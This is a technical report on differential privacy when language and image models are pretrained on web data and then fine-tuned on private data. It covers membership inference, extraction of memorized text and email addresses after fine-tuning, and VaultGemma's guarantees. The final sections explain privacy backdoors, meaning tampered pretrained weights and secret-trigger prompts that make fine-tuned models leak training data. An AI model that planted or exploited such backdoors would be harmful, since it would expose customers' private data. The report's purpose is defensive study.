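Fine-tuning concealed little when the two tasks were similar. A standard attack directly on the pretrained models reached an AUC of 0.975 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.832 for CIFAR-100, not much higher than the new attack achieved through the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning concealed much more when the tasks were different. Learning the cat and dog breeds required retraining all the models' weights, and the new attack then did only slightly better than guessing.

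For most of the other image models, the researchers trained only a new last layer, which favours the attacker. When they retrained 96% of the weights of the Tiny ImageNet models, the attack's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.823, and the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 20.7% to 7.7%.

#### The effect of DP fine-tuning

DP weakened the attack only slightly, and halving ε from 1 to 0.5 made almost no difference. Abascal and colleagues think the attack weakened because the models became worse at their task. This is plausible, since they added noise only when training the last layer and left the frozen layers unchanged.

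We can compare these results with what a real guarantee for the pretraining data would allow. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, explain that DP is equivalent to a limit on the errors of anyone who tries to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. One form of this limit is

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 0.5, an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate could find only about 0.16% of members. The attack on the CIFAR-100 models found 3.3%, about twenty times as many. Its AUC was 0.72, above the maximum of 0.62 possible at ε = 0.5. These models therefore cannot have an ε = 0.5 guarantee for their pretraining photographs, even though they have one for their fine-tuning data.

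Extending the privacy guarantee to the first training stage makes a large difference. Abascal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a standard attack queried models trained with DP-SGD directly on the data in question and did no better than guessing, even at ε = 8.

#### Why similar tasks leak more

Abascal and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a much simpler example, in which the "model" is just an average. Someone has many public records, n in total, and a few private ones. They want to estimate the average of the population from which the private records come. The public records come from a slightly different population, but including them can still help because there are so many. If x̄ is the public average and ȳ the private one, the estimate is

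μ̂ = α · x̄ + (1 − α) · ȳ

where α is the weight on the public data. To test whether a record was among the public data, the attacker checks whether the estimate and the record deviate from their expected values in the same direction. The resulting score averages zero for a non-member. For a member it averages αd/n, where d is the number of measurements in each record, because the record itself contributed to the estimate.

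When the two populations are more similar, the best weight on the public data is higher and the attack is easier. In an example with 12,000 measurements per record, the best weight was 0.77 and the attack's AUC was 0.96. Doubling the distance between the populations lowered the best weight to 0.51 and the AUC to 0.78. If neural networks behave similarly, the attack works best in the cases where public data help most. The results for images fit this pattern, although they cover only a few tasks.

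#### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the record itself, samples resembling both datasets, knowledge of the target's design and training procedure, and enough computing power to pretrain more than a hundred models. The target must also return numerical confidence scores. Abascal and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong attacker, and call it a reasonable starting point for a new kind of attack.

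Some of these requirements can be relaxed. When the target returned a score for just its top label, the AUC in the main CIFAR-100 experiment fell only from 0.777 to 0.764. Replacing the neural network with logistic regression, a simpler and faster method, had the same small effect. But few attackers could pretrain even one modern language model, let alone 128.

Abascal and colleagues could not do this either. For text, they fine-tuned up to 64 copies of a single published model, Transformer-XL, which has 283 million parameters. They had no version of the pretrained model that lacked a particular passage, so they trained one metaclassifier to separate passages in the model's training set from passages outside it. The text experiments are weaker evidence than the image experiments, because the metaclassifier may have picked up other differences between the two groups of passages.

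### Larger language models

Research on larger language models suggests that this concern is serious. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that membership inference often fails against large models pretrained on web-scale data, and that apparent successes often come from differences between the member and non-member texts. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that such attacks have had limited success on pretrained models but work much better on fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and developers often train on them several times. The pretraining results do not show that an attacker could identify a typical web page in our company's pretraining data from its chatbot's answers.

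Fine-tuning can make text that a model has already memorized easier to extract. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) calls this well established. It describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT to disable its chatbot training, then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had memorized before the fine-tuning.

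Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found a much larger effect with an apparently harmless task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, using novels by Haruki Murakami. They then gave the models summaries of books by 32 other authors and generated 100 passages from each summary. They measured how much of each book the models reproduced in runs of at least five words, ignoring phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% on average, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 49%, and GPT-4o reproduced 92% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman.

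These percentages make the models look more like copies of the books than they are. About three quarters of the reproduced text was in runs of five to nine words, and less than 6% was in runs of 50 words or more. But the models reproduced long passages from a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

The text almost certainly came from pretraining. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, they extracted about as much of another author's book as they had after fine-tuning on Murakami's. When they fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead, they extracted almost no long runs of text. They also found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a great deal of text without post-training but very little with it. Fine-tuning the post-trained version on Murakami restored most of the ability, so post-training had apparently hidden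 the memorized text without removing it.

Language models can memorize popular novels more easily than most personal details because many copies of the novels appear online. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested personal details directly, using names and email addresses from the Enron corpus and six smaller language models of up to 4 billion parameters. After the models had learned the addresses, further training on Wikipedia text made the addresses harder to recall.

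The researchers then prompted each model for email addresses, kept the 50 answers to which it gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on those answers without checking whether they were correct. This increased the number of target addresses the models could recall by 6 to 21 out of 100. GPT-2 Medium, for example, went from 42 to 63. The method also worked when the people in the fine-tuning data were not the people whose addresses the researchers wanted.

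Earlier exposure to the target addresses mattered. An otherwise matching model that had never seen them could produce 13, probably because company addresses follow a pattern, and it still produced 13 after the same fine-tuning update. The method recovered far less when names and answers were paired at random, and almost nothing extra after the researchers had used an unlearning method to suppress the addresses.

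Neither team fine-tuned with DP, so we do not know whether DP noise would prevent these effects. The definition of DP does not guarantee that it would. DP limits the effect of each fine-tuning record on the model, but the records together can still change the model greatly, as they must for it to learn anything. In both experiments, the model learned one task from many examples.

Some evidence suggests that DP fine-tuning leaves earlier knowledge intact. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without DP. They then tested the resulting versions on 250 other articles from GPT-J's pretraining data and found no significant difference in factual accuracy. The test covered general facts, and personal details might behave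 differently, but the result gives no reason to expect DP's noise to erase a memorized phone number.

### Pretraining with differential privacy

The direct remedy is to use DP in pretraining as well. Suppose pretraining, P, satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-DP for the web text and fine-tuning, F, satisfies (ε₂, δ₂)-DP for the messages. The finished model then has both guarantees. Fine-tuning doesn't use the web text again, so it cannot weaken the first guarantee. The second holds for any starting weights. This assumes that no record is in both datasets.

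The main example, Google's VaultGemma, has a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the woman's phone number occurred in only one of its training sequences, this budget would keep the chance of a correct completion below one in a billion, compared with 95% for our company's chatbot.

The model's developers also ran the usual 50-token memorization test on about a million passages from its training data. They detected no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some passages.

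The guarantee doesn't cover VaultGemma's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. VaultGemma uses the same tokenizer as other Gemma models, and Google built it without DP. Strictly speaking, VaultGemma is therefore also a function of two inputs, and the theorem protects only one of them. This matters little in practice because a list of 256,000 tokens can reveal far less than a billion weights.

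The main drawback of training with DP is that the model is less capable. VaultGemma got 51.8% right on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 71.3% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 51.1% for a version of GPT-2 from 2019. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, developers who use DP should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. Accepting a higher ε helps less and less unless they also add computation or data, so scaling up such a model is expensive.

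Ramesh and colleagues measured a different drawback by asking models to write encyclopedia articles and checking how many of their claims the real articles supported. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the real articles were all written after its release and VaultGemma had probably seen them in training. On AI topics, VaultGemma's 43.2% beat GPT-2's 27.7% but trailed Gemma 3's 51.9%. When models trained with DP had failed to learn a fact, they tended to make a false claim rather than omit the fact, which is a serious problem for a support assistant.

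VaultGemma was the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. Ramesh and colleagues still used it to represent private pretraining a year later, so there was probably no clearly better successor by then.

### Sequences and people

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google packed short documents together and split long ones to make these sequences, so a sequence may contain several documents or only part of one. A person's details may also appear in many sequences, so a guarantee for one sequence does not cover everything about that person.

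Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If a fact occurs in k sequences, we can remove them one at a time and apply the DP inequality at each step. Let p be the probability of some outcome when none of the k sequences is in the training data. With all of them included, the probability is at most

e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The table applies this formula, with VaultGemma's values of ε and δ, to a ten-digit phone number. A model trained without the sequences would guess the number with a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

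| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance of a correct completion that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | no limit |

These are worst-case limits, and the real chances may be far lower. But a guarantee that is very strong for a single sequence can disappear after a dozen repetitions. If a number appears in 12 sequences, a model could recite it every time without violating the theorem, just as our company's chatbot could.

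Some of the repetition comes from the training process. Google sampled documents from better sources more often, so a single document could enter VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record. Removing duplicates would solve this part of the problem, but different pages would still give the same information in different words.

According to Google's announcement, VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide information that many sequences contain. This makes the model useful, since widely known facts appear on many pages. However, the formula cannot distinguish these facts from sensitive information that is also widespread. One of the working credentials in Common Crawl's archive appeared 57,029 times, and a person who has been in the news may have their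 name and home town on hundreds of pages.

In practice, DP can keep a model from learning repeated facts even where the theorem falls well short of guaranteeing it. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without DP, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and the threshold depends on the size of the dataset and the batches as well as on ε. VaultGemma can answer some factual questions at ε ≤ 2, which shows that models trained with DP do learn repeated information when training is large enough.

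A better unit would be everything that comes from one person, and Google recommends this user-level protection where developers can match data to users. That is possible for our company's messages, but web pages often have no identifiable author, and the same person may write under several names. Even perfect authorship records would not fully solve the problem, because people also write about each other. If twelve people each post the woman's phone number, a guarantee for each author protects those twelve separately, but there are still twelve chances for the model to memorize her number.

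## When private data resemble or repeat the pretraining data

The guarantee for fine-tuning compares two training runs that use the same web text and differ in one customer's message. This is the comparison she cares about if the web text has nothing to do with her, but it is less useful to her if the web text already contains her message.

Private data can relate to pretraining data in three ways. The same record can be in both, for example if a customer posts her complaint on a public forum and also sends it to our company. The pretraining data can contain different records of the same kind, such as other people's complaints to similar companies. Or the private data can be unlike anything in the pretraining data.

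If a record appears in both the pretraining data and the private data, the theorem still holds but guarantees much less than the customer would expect. Similarity alone doesn't affect the theorem, but it may make attacks easier, and it makes it hard to tell whether private training taught the model anything new. When the data are unrelated, the main question is whether pretraining still helps.

### One record in both datasets

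Suppose a customer posts a complaint containing her ten-digit phone number on a forum, and the post ends up in the web text used for pretraining. She sends the same complaint to the company, which fine-tunes the model at ε = 0.5. The table gives made-up probabilities that the finished model completes her number correctly, all consistent with the guarantee if we ignore δ.

| Forum post in the web text | Message in the fine-tuning data | Chance of a correct completion |
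|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 65% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 1 in 7 billion |
| No | No | 1 in 10 billion |

If the post is in the web text, removing her message lowers the chance from 65% to 60%. This is within the guarantee, which allows anything from 36% to 76% with the message when the chance is 60% without it. If the post is not in the web text, the guarantee allows the message to raise the chance from 1 in 10 billion to at most about 1 in 6 billion.

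Removing both copies lowers the chance from 65% to 1 in 10 billion. A guarantee would need an ε of about 22.6 to allow such a large difference. Writing x for the complaint, DP fine-tuning gives

Pr[M(D_pub + x, D_priv + x) ∈ S] ≤ e^0.5 · Pr[M(D_pub + x, D_priv) ∈ S] + δ

The web text on the right still contains x. To compare the first model with one that never used the complaint, we would also need a bound on the effect of removing x from D_pub, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide. If pretraining had its own guarantee at ε = 2, the two budgets would add up to 2.5, provided the post and the message each count as one record.

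The company can therefore truthfully tell her that sending the message added little to her risk. But she would probably understand "private" to mean that the model is unlikely to reveal what the message says, and the company cannot truthfully tell her that.

Abascal and colleagues tested this case by putting about 1,000 photographs in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data of their image classifiers. At ε = 0.5, their attack through the fine-tuned model found 2.5% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Using DP in both stages at that budget would have limited the attack to finding 0.16% of members. At ε = 1, the attack found 4.2%, against a limit of 0.27%. The guarantee still holds for the fine-tuning copy but never covered the two copies together, so their conclusion that it fails for people in both datasets is not quite accurate.

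They also think such overlap is likely, because pretraining datasets are too large for anyone to inspect by hand. Our company could search the web text for its customers' messages and leave any matches out of fine-tuning, but most developers don't disclose their pretraining data. A search for exact copies would also miss a complaint the customer had reworded.

### A benchmark of similar and unrelated data

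The most systematic test of similarity comes from Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They mainly used Pythia 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Its pretraining data, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, are known, so the researchers could choose fine-tuning data with a known relation to them:

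- **Exact overlap:** books from the part of the Pile that Pythia trained on.
- **Similar data:** books, computer code and Enron emails from the part that the Pile's creators had held out.
- **Unrelated data:** SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and articles from the German Wikipedia.

They fine-tuned the model on each dataset in four ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and last-layer tuning changes only the final layer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices. Prefix tuning also freezes the weights, and trains artificial inputs that the model processes before the real text. They chose settings that gave the four methods similar prediction errors on each dataset, because a method that learns less usually also leaks less.

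Their main attack, RMIA (robust membership inference attack), works roughly as follows:

1. Measure how badly the fine-tuned model predicts a text.
2. Adjust this for how badly a reference model predicts the same text, so that easy texts don't look like members.
3. Do the same for a random set of other texts.
4. Score the text by the share of the others that it beats.

In the strongest version, the reference is a shadow model fine-tuned in the same way as the target, but on a different part of the same dataset. The table gives this version's average AUC. The columns for similar data include the books with exact overlap.

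| Method | Unrelated, ε = 8 | Similar, ε = 8 | Unrelated, ε = 0.1 | Similar, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Without DP, the attack was almost perfect on both kinds of data, with averages of 0.98 and 1.00. Marek and colleagues conclude that, at the same ε, data closer to the pretraining data are at greater risk.

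The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. At ε = 8, the AUC for SAMSum was 0.78, about the same as for the similar datasets, so the whole gap comes from German Wikipedia, at 0.67. By the paper's own measure, SAMSum is only slightly further from the Pile than the Enron emails are. The tuning method also matters more than similarity. Moving from unrelated to similar data raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.90 for prefix tuning but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.70 for last-layer tuning. Still, similar data had the higher average at ε = 8 in six of the seven models trained on the Pile, the exception being GPT-Neo 1.3B, with 0.81 for similar data and 0.84 for unrelated data.

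Exact overlap made almost no difference. At ε = 8, the AUC was 0.76 for books that Pythia had already seen and 0.77 for books that it had not. This need not contradict the phone number example, because the attack tries to tell whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. The non-members probably also came from the pretraining data. If so, the pretraining copy was present for members and non-members alike and could not help the attacker distinguish them. The result therefore measures the effect of removing only the fine-tuning copy, which DP does limit, and not the effect of removing both copies.

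### The highest AUC that differential privacy allows

DP sets a maximum AUC for any attack on the fine-tuning data, so we can check these results against theory. Let f be the attack's false-positive rate and t its true-positive rate. If δ = 0, DP requires both

t ≤ e^ε · f  and  1 − f ≤ e^ε · (1 − t)

The first is the limit on true positives given earlier, and the second is the same limit for saying "non-member". On a graph of t against f, the best curve that both inequalities allow rises steeply from the bottom left corner, then bends and rises gently to the top right corner. It bends where f = 1/(1 + e^ε) and t = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At that point 1 − f = t, so the area under the curve is

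½ · f · t + ½ · (1 − f) · (1 + t) = ½ · t · (f + 1 + t) = t

The highest possible AUC is therefore e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1, 0.622 at ε = 0.5, 0.731 at ε = 1 and 0.9997 at ε = 8. It is also the highest confidence an attacker can reach after starting at 50%. The photographs that Abascal and colleagues put in both datasets had AUCs of 0.686 at ε = 0.5 and 0.748 at ε = 1. Both exceed the maximum for their ε, which is possible because no guarantee covered both copies.

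At ε = 8, almost any AUC is possible. But at ε = 0.1, seven of the eight averages for individual methods in the table exceed the maximum of 0.525, and full fine-tuning on similar data reaches 0.75. A clever attack cannot explain this, because the maximum applies to every attack, whatever the attacker knows about the other records. A reasonable δ cannot explain it either. Including δ raises the maximum to 1 − (1 − δ)²/(1 + e^ε), so an AUC of 0.75 would require a δ of about 0.27. Marek and colleagues do not give their δ, but practitioners normally use values thousands of times smaller.

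#### Possible explanations

The reference model could explain the AUC of 0.75. It trained on a different part of the same dataset, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose the non-members. If they took them from that part, the reference model would predict them slightly better than other texts, and the attack could use this difference to recognize them even if the target revealed nothing. However, if the reference model also had DP at ε = 0.1, the two models together would allow an AUC of at most 0.55. The reference model can therefore explain 0.75 only if it had weaker protection than the target.

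Related texts are another possibility. The guarantee covers one chunk of 256 tokens, and a book contains hundreds of chunks. If each book was placed entirely among the members or entirely among the non-members, the attack could infer a chunk's membership from what the model had learned from the rest of the book. Eleven related chunks at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 1.1, which allows an AUC of 0.75.

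Members and non-members might also have been different kinds of text. This seems less likely, because an attack that used no reference model, only the words to which the target model assigned the lowest probabilities, scored between 0.50 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1.

Finally, the training may not have provided the stated ε, perhaps because of a mistake in the noise or the accounting. One result suggests this. The researchers added strings of random tokens to 1% of the texts and measured how highly the model ranked the true string among 256 alternatives, a test that uses no reference model. Random guessing would score about 1.44 on their scale, and the maximum is 8. Full fine-tuning on similar data scored 1.56 at ε = 8 but 3.74 at the stricter ε = 0.1. However, the strings in each dataset shared a small set of tokens, so the model may have learned those tokens from many texts together, which DP allows.

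Other results suggest that the high AUC does not reflect what the target learned. With the original Pythia 1B as the reference, the AUC for full fine-tuning on similar data at ε = 0.1 fell from 0.75 to 0.51. After full fine-tuning at that budget, the model predicted all six datasets slightly worse than before. On the books and the code, the main attack did slightly better at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 8, although the stricter budget should make the attack harder.

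The published details don't settle which explanation is right, and more than one may apply. But 0.75 should not be taken as the risk to a customer at a correctly implemented ε = 0.1. The comparison at ε = 8 used the same method, so it is also in some doubt. Similar data still have a higher average AUC than unrelated data at ε = 8 (0.55 versus 0.51) when the original Pythia 1B is the reference. This attack is also more realistic, because anyone can download the original model, while few attackers have another part of the company's private data. Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1. The theory gives good reason to avoid ε = 8, but their measurements are not good evidence for setting the threshold at 0.1.

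### Whether private training adds anything

Similarity also affects how we judge how useful private training is. If the web text already contains thousands of similar complaints, a model may handle the company's messages well without learning anything from them. In that case, a good score after private fine-tuning comes mostly from pretraining.

Tramèr and colleagues made this objection to the field's standard benchmarks. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then train privately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. All ten CIFAR-10 categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, are also in ImageNet. A model that has learned to recognize cats in large photographs only needs to adjust to small ones, so it is debatable whether the benchmark tests private learning at all, even if the two sets have no photographs in common.

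CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, reaches 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on any of it, which means ε = 0. The best models reach about 99%, so private learning can add less than three points. Results are also hard to compare because researchers use different public data. For CIFAR-10, they have used all of ImageNet, 2,000 random photographs from it, and a single specially designed image.

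These benchmarks were meant to be convenient tests of general methods, and CIFAR-10 may be good enough for comparing two methods that start from the same pretrained model. The objection is to drawing conclusions about hospitals from it, because sensitive data may be poorly represented on the web. BASIC-L, a large model trained on web images, got 85.7% on ImageNet without further training but only 59.6% on a two-way medical imaging test, where guessing would get about 50%.

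In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) also treat CIFAR-10 as a sensitive dataset and privately fine-tune Stable Diffusion to produce artificial versions of its images. They acknowledge that the pretraining data may overlap with the sensitive data, so they test several pretrained models and compare methods only within each one. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how well the methods would work on data not found on the web.

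Their results show that familiar data can still be difficult for private training. They trained a classifier on the artificial images and tested it on real ones. At ε = 10, an earlier method that applied LoRA throughout the model's attention layers reached 13.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Their method, which trains only the parts with the largest gradients, reached 74.6%. Without DP, LoRA reached 82.4%. The pretrained model was the same each time, so here the benchmark did measure differences in private training.

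#### Evidence from medical images

Medical data are a better test. Tramèr and colleagues describe later work in which researchers pretrained models on large public image sets and privately fine-tuned them on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The private models performed nearly as well as the best non-private ones. This suggests that public pretraining can work even for specialized data, but the researchers did not train a private model from scratch, so we cannot tell how much the pretraining helped.

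The chest X-ray comparisons described earlier included models without pretraining. Pretraining helped only a little where these models already performed well, and a lot where they performed poorly. A high score on chest X-rays is therefore weak evidence that public pretraining helps.

Theory gives reasons to expect mixed results. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) analyse a small image classifier in which each image contains one useful pattern and one patch of random noise. The model's error depends on the strength of the pattern relative to the noise that DP-SGD adds. They conclude that private fine-tuning works less well the more the patterns in the public and private data differ, and that public pretraining is not guaranteed to help.

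This is consistent with the large benefits Thaker and colleagues found on tasks that are rare on the web, because very different pictures can share useful features. An edge detector learned from photographs of dogs may help with satellite images. But both theories use very simple models, and a hospital can't use either one to predict whether its data share enough features with the web.

In the benchmark by Marek and colleagues, private fine-tuning added little to language models when the data were already familiar. At ε = 8, the average prediction error for held-out books fell only from 3.011 to 3.002, and for code and emails it rose slightly. For the SAMSum conversations, which have an unfamiliar format, it fell from 2.747 to 2.456. German Wikipedia was also unfamiliar, but its error did not change, so unfamiliar data do not guarantee a benefit. Our company should compare its private model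 with the downloaded one before accepting any privacy risk. If the downloaded model is as good, there is no reason to train on the messages.

### Surrogate public data

One way to avoid overlap is to use surrogate public data, which resemble the private data but are made without using any private records. The single image designed for pretraining before training on CIFAR-10 is an extreme example. Our company could write a program that combines its product names with common faults to produce artificial complaints, and train on these before the real ones. The artificial complaints would not contain any customer's message, and the company could make as many as it wanted.

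The company would have to design the program without consulting the messages. If staff kept adjusting it until the results looked like real complaints, the artificial data would depend on the private data, and the theorem for fine-tuning would no longer cover everything the messages had influenced. They could make the adjustments with a DP method, but this would use up some of the privacy budget.

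A language model would write more realistic complaints than a simple program. But it would have been trained on web text, and could repeat the customer's forum post, including the phone number. A downloaded model fine-tuned on artificial complaints has the same problem. Surrogate data remove the overlap only if they replace all of the web text, and a few templates cannot teach a model English. Surrogate data seem more promising for narrow tasks, such as sorting records with a fixed set of fields, than for a support assistant.

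### Auditing both stages

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its patients' records, and a patient finds that the model can output her data. The data may have come from the web text used in pretraining, the hospital's records or both, and she cannot determine which from an audit of fine-tuning alone. Marek and colleagues therefore propose four audits, each a guessing game about whether a record was in the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or both.

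| Audit | Models the attacker sees | What the attacker must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretrained | Whether the record was in the pretraining data |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Whether it was in the fine-tuning data |
| Joint | Both | Whether it was in the fine-tuning data, knowing whether it was in the pretraining data; or whether it was in both datasets or neither |
| Pretraining, after fine-tuning | Both | Whether it was in the pretraining data, knowing that it was not in the fine-tuning data |

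DP fine-tuning limits the attacker's success in the fine-tuning audit. It also does so in the joint audit if the attacker knows whether the record was in the pretraining data, but it sets no limit when the record was in both datasets or neither. The customer's record is in both if she posted her complaint on a forum. A company that reports only the fine-tuning audit could therefore get an excellent result even though its model outputs her number.

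In the fine-tuning audit, the researchers measured how much memorized pretraining text survives fine-tuning. They started with 505 passages that a larger Pythia model had memorized. After most kinds of private fine-tuning, Pythia 1B could still complete more than 460 of them. Prefix tuning at ε = 0.1 had the largest effect but only reduced this to about 430, probably because the noisy artificial inputs disrupt the model's recall.

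They did not carry out the joint audit, which requires the most computation. A direct version requires pretraining one model with a record and another without it, then fine-tuning both. Abascal and colleagues could do something similar with small image classifiers, but it would be impractical for a large language model. Comparing texts from the pretraining data with texts that the developer randomly held out takes less computation, but it measures average leakage and can miss a person whose details are unusually easy to extract.

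Our company could audit its own fine-tuning by randomly leaving out some messages and testing whether an attacker can tell which ones were left out. For the other audits, it would need to know what was in the web text and what was held out, which only the provider of the pretrained model can disclose.

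## When the provider of the pretrained model is dishonest

Our company relies on the provider for the weights as well as for information about the web text. A dishonest provider can alter the weights so that fine-tuning leaves a readable copy of some customers' messages inside the finished model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how this can work. The attacker tampers with the weights once, before the company downloads them, and never touches the company's data or training code. The attacker doesn't have to be the original developer, because anyone can upload an altered copy of a popular model to a site such as Hugging Face.

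### How a gradient can contain a training example

A neural network consists of many small units. A common kind multiplies its inputs x by its weights w, adds a constant b (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

h = max(0, w · x + b)

Training works out how the model's error L would change with each of these numbers. When the unit is active, the chain rule of calculus gives

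∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · x  and  ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂h

The gradient for the weights is the input multiplied by a single number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back the exact input. For example, if the input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and the number is 3, the gradients are (0.6, 2.1, 1.5) and 3.

This is also true of an honest network, but it rarely matters there. Many examples in a batch activate the same unit, so their gradients add together and become hard to tell apart, and thousands of later steps obscure them further. An inactive unit has a gradient of zero, so an example that doesn't activate it contributes nothing to its update.

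Feng and Tramèr exploit both facts by setting a unit's starting weights so that very few training examples activate it. The first example to activate it triggers an update that stores the example in the weights and pushes the unit so far below its activation threshold that no later example can activate it. The stored example stays unchanged until training ends, and the attacker recovers it by comparing the final weights with the original ones. A model can contain many such units, each storing a different example.

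The traps sometimes fail. A unit switches off only if the model misclassifies the captured example, which is likely when there are many categories. Otherwise the unit stays open and mixes several examples, and in a large network the resulting gradients can ruin the whole model.

### What the attack recovered

Feng and Tramèr first tested a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs and recovered images that were mostly indistinguishable from the originals. They then tested transformers, the type of network behind most current models, and recovered recognizable grey versions of whole photographs from an image model fine-tuned to recognize 101 kinds of object. They also recovered training questions almost word for word, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?", from BERT, an older language model.

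Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples, not whole datasets. After fine-tuning, the altered image model got 82.6% of test images right, compared with 95.0% for the original, partly because the traps took up capacity that the model would otherwise use. They suggest that an attacker could make up for this by starting from a larger model, but they did not test it. They also report only training runs in which the model kept working.

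These results require white-box access, meaning the attacker can inspect the finished weights. With query access alone, the researchers recovered a training image from the small network using fewer than 10,000 queries, but they did not do the same for a transformer.

Membership inference is much easier with query access. The attacker sets a unit to respond to just one record, such as a particular customer's message. The weights connected to that unit change only if the company trains on the record. Without DP, the attacker can then query the model with the record before and after fine-tuning and tell with certainty whether the company trained on it. As in any membership inference attack, the attacker must already have the record.

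Our company's case differs from these experiments in important ways. Feng and Tramèr assumed the victim retrains all the weights to sort inputs into categories, and they left LoRA to future work. Our company wants a model that writes answers, and may well use LoRA to save computation.

### Attacks that need less access

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, developed a weaker attack at about the same time. It recovers no text, but it needs only query access with confidence scores and makes no assumption about how the victim fine-tunes. The attacker trains the model to predict a list of target records unusually badly (for image models) or unusually well (for language models). After fine-tuning, the model's predictions differ more between targets that are in the private data and those that are not, so the attacker can tell them apart more easily.

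The table shows the share of members the attack found when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. The image model is CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The language model is GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text containing personal details.

| Model and fine-tuning method | Honest weights | Tampered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Images, all weights | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Images, last layer only | 2.4% | 32.4% |
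| Text, all weights | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Text, LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Text, LoRA on a model compressed to 4 bits | 1.6% | 4.9% |

The tampering was also hard to notice, since it barely changed the models' performance after full fine-tuning. The attack also found 66.4% of members that were not on the attacker's list but came from the same source. However, the researchers inserted each set of personal details ten times, which makes memorization easier, and the language model is tiny by current standards.

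Larger generative models are vulnerable too. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tampered with four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each one to repeat users' queries from its training data whenever it received a secret instruction. After someone else fine-tuned the model on new queries, the same instruction made it repeat those. By only prompting the fine-tuned model, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word, and 94.9% in an ideal case where they knew which words the queries began with. Fine-tuning with LoRA hardly weakened the attack, and more passes through the private data strengthened it.

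This attack works only if the company trains the model to predict the customers' messages as well as the staff's answers, which is the default in some popular software. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the answers alone, the average share of a query that the model reproduced fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. Even a model that nobody had tampered with reproduced 13.4% when trained on both. The attack also involves sampling 2,000 answers for each opening word, which a company could notice.

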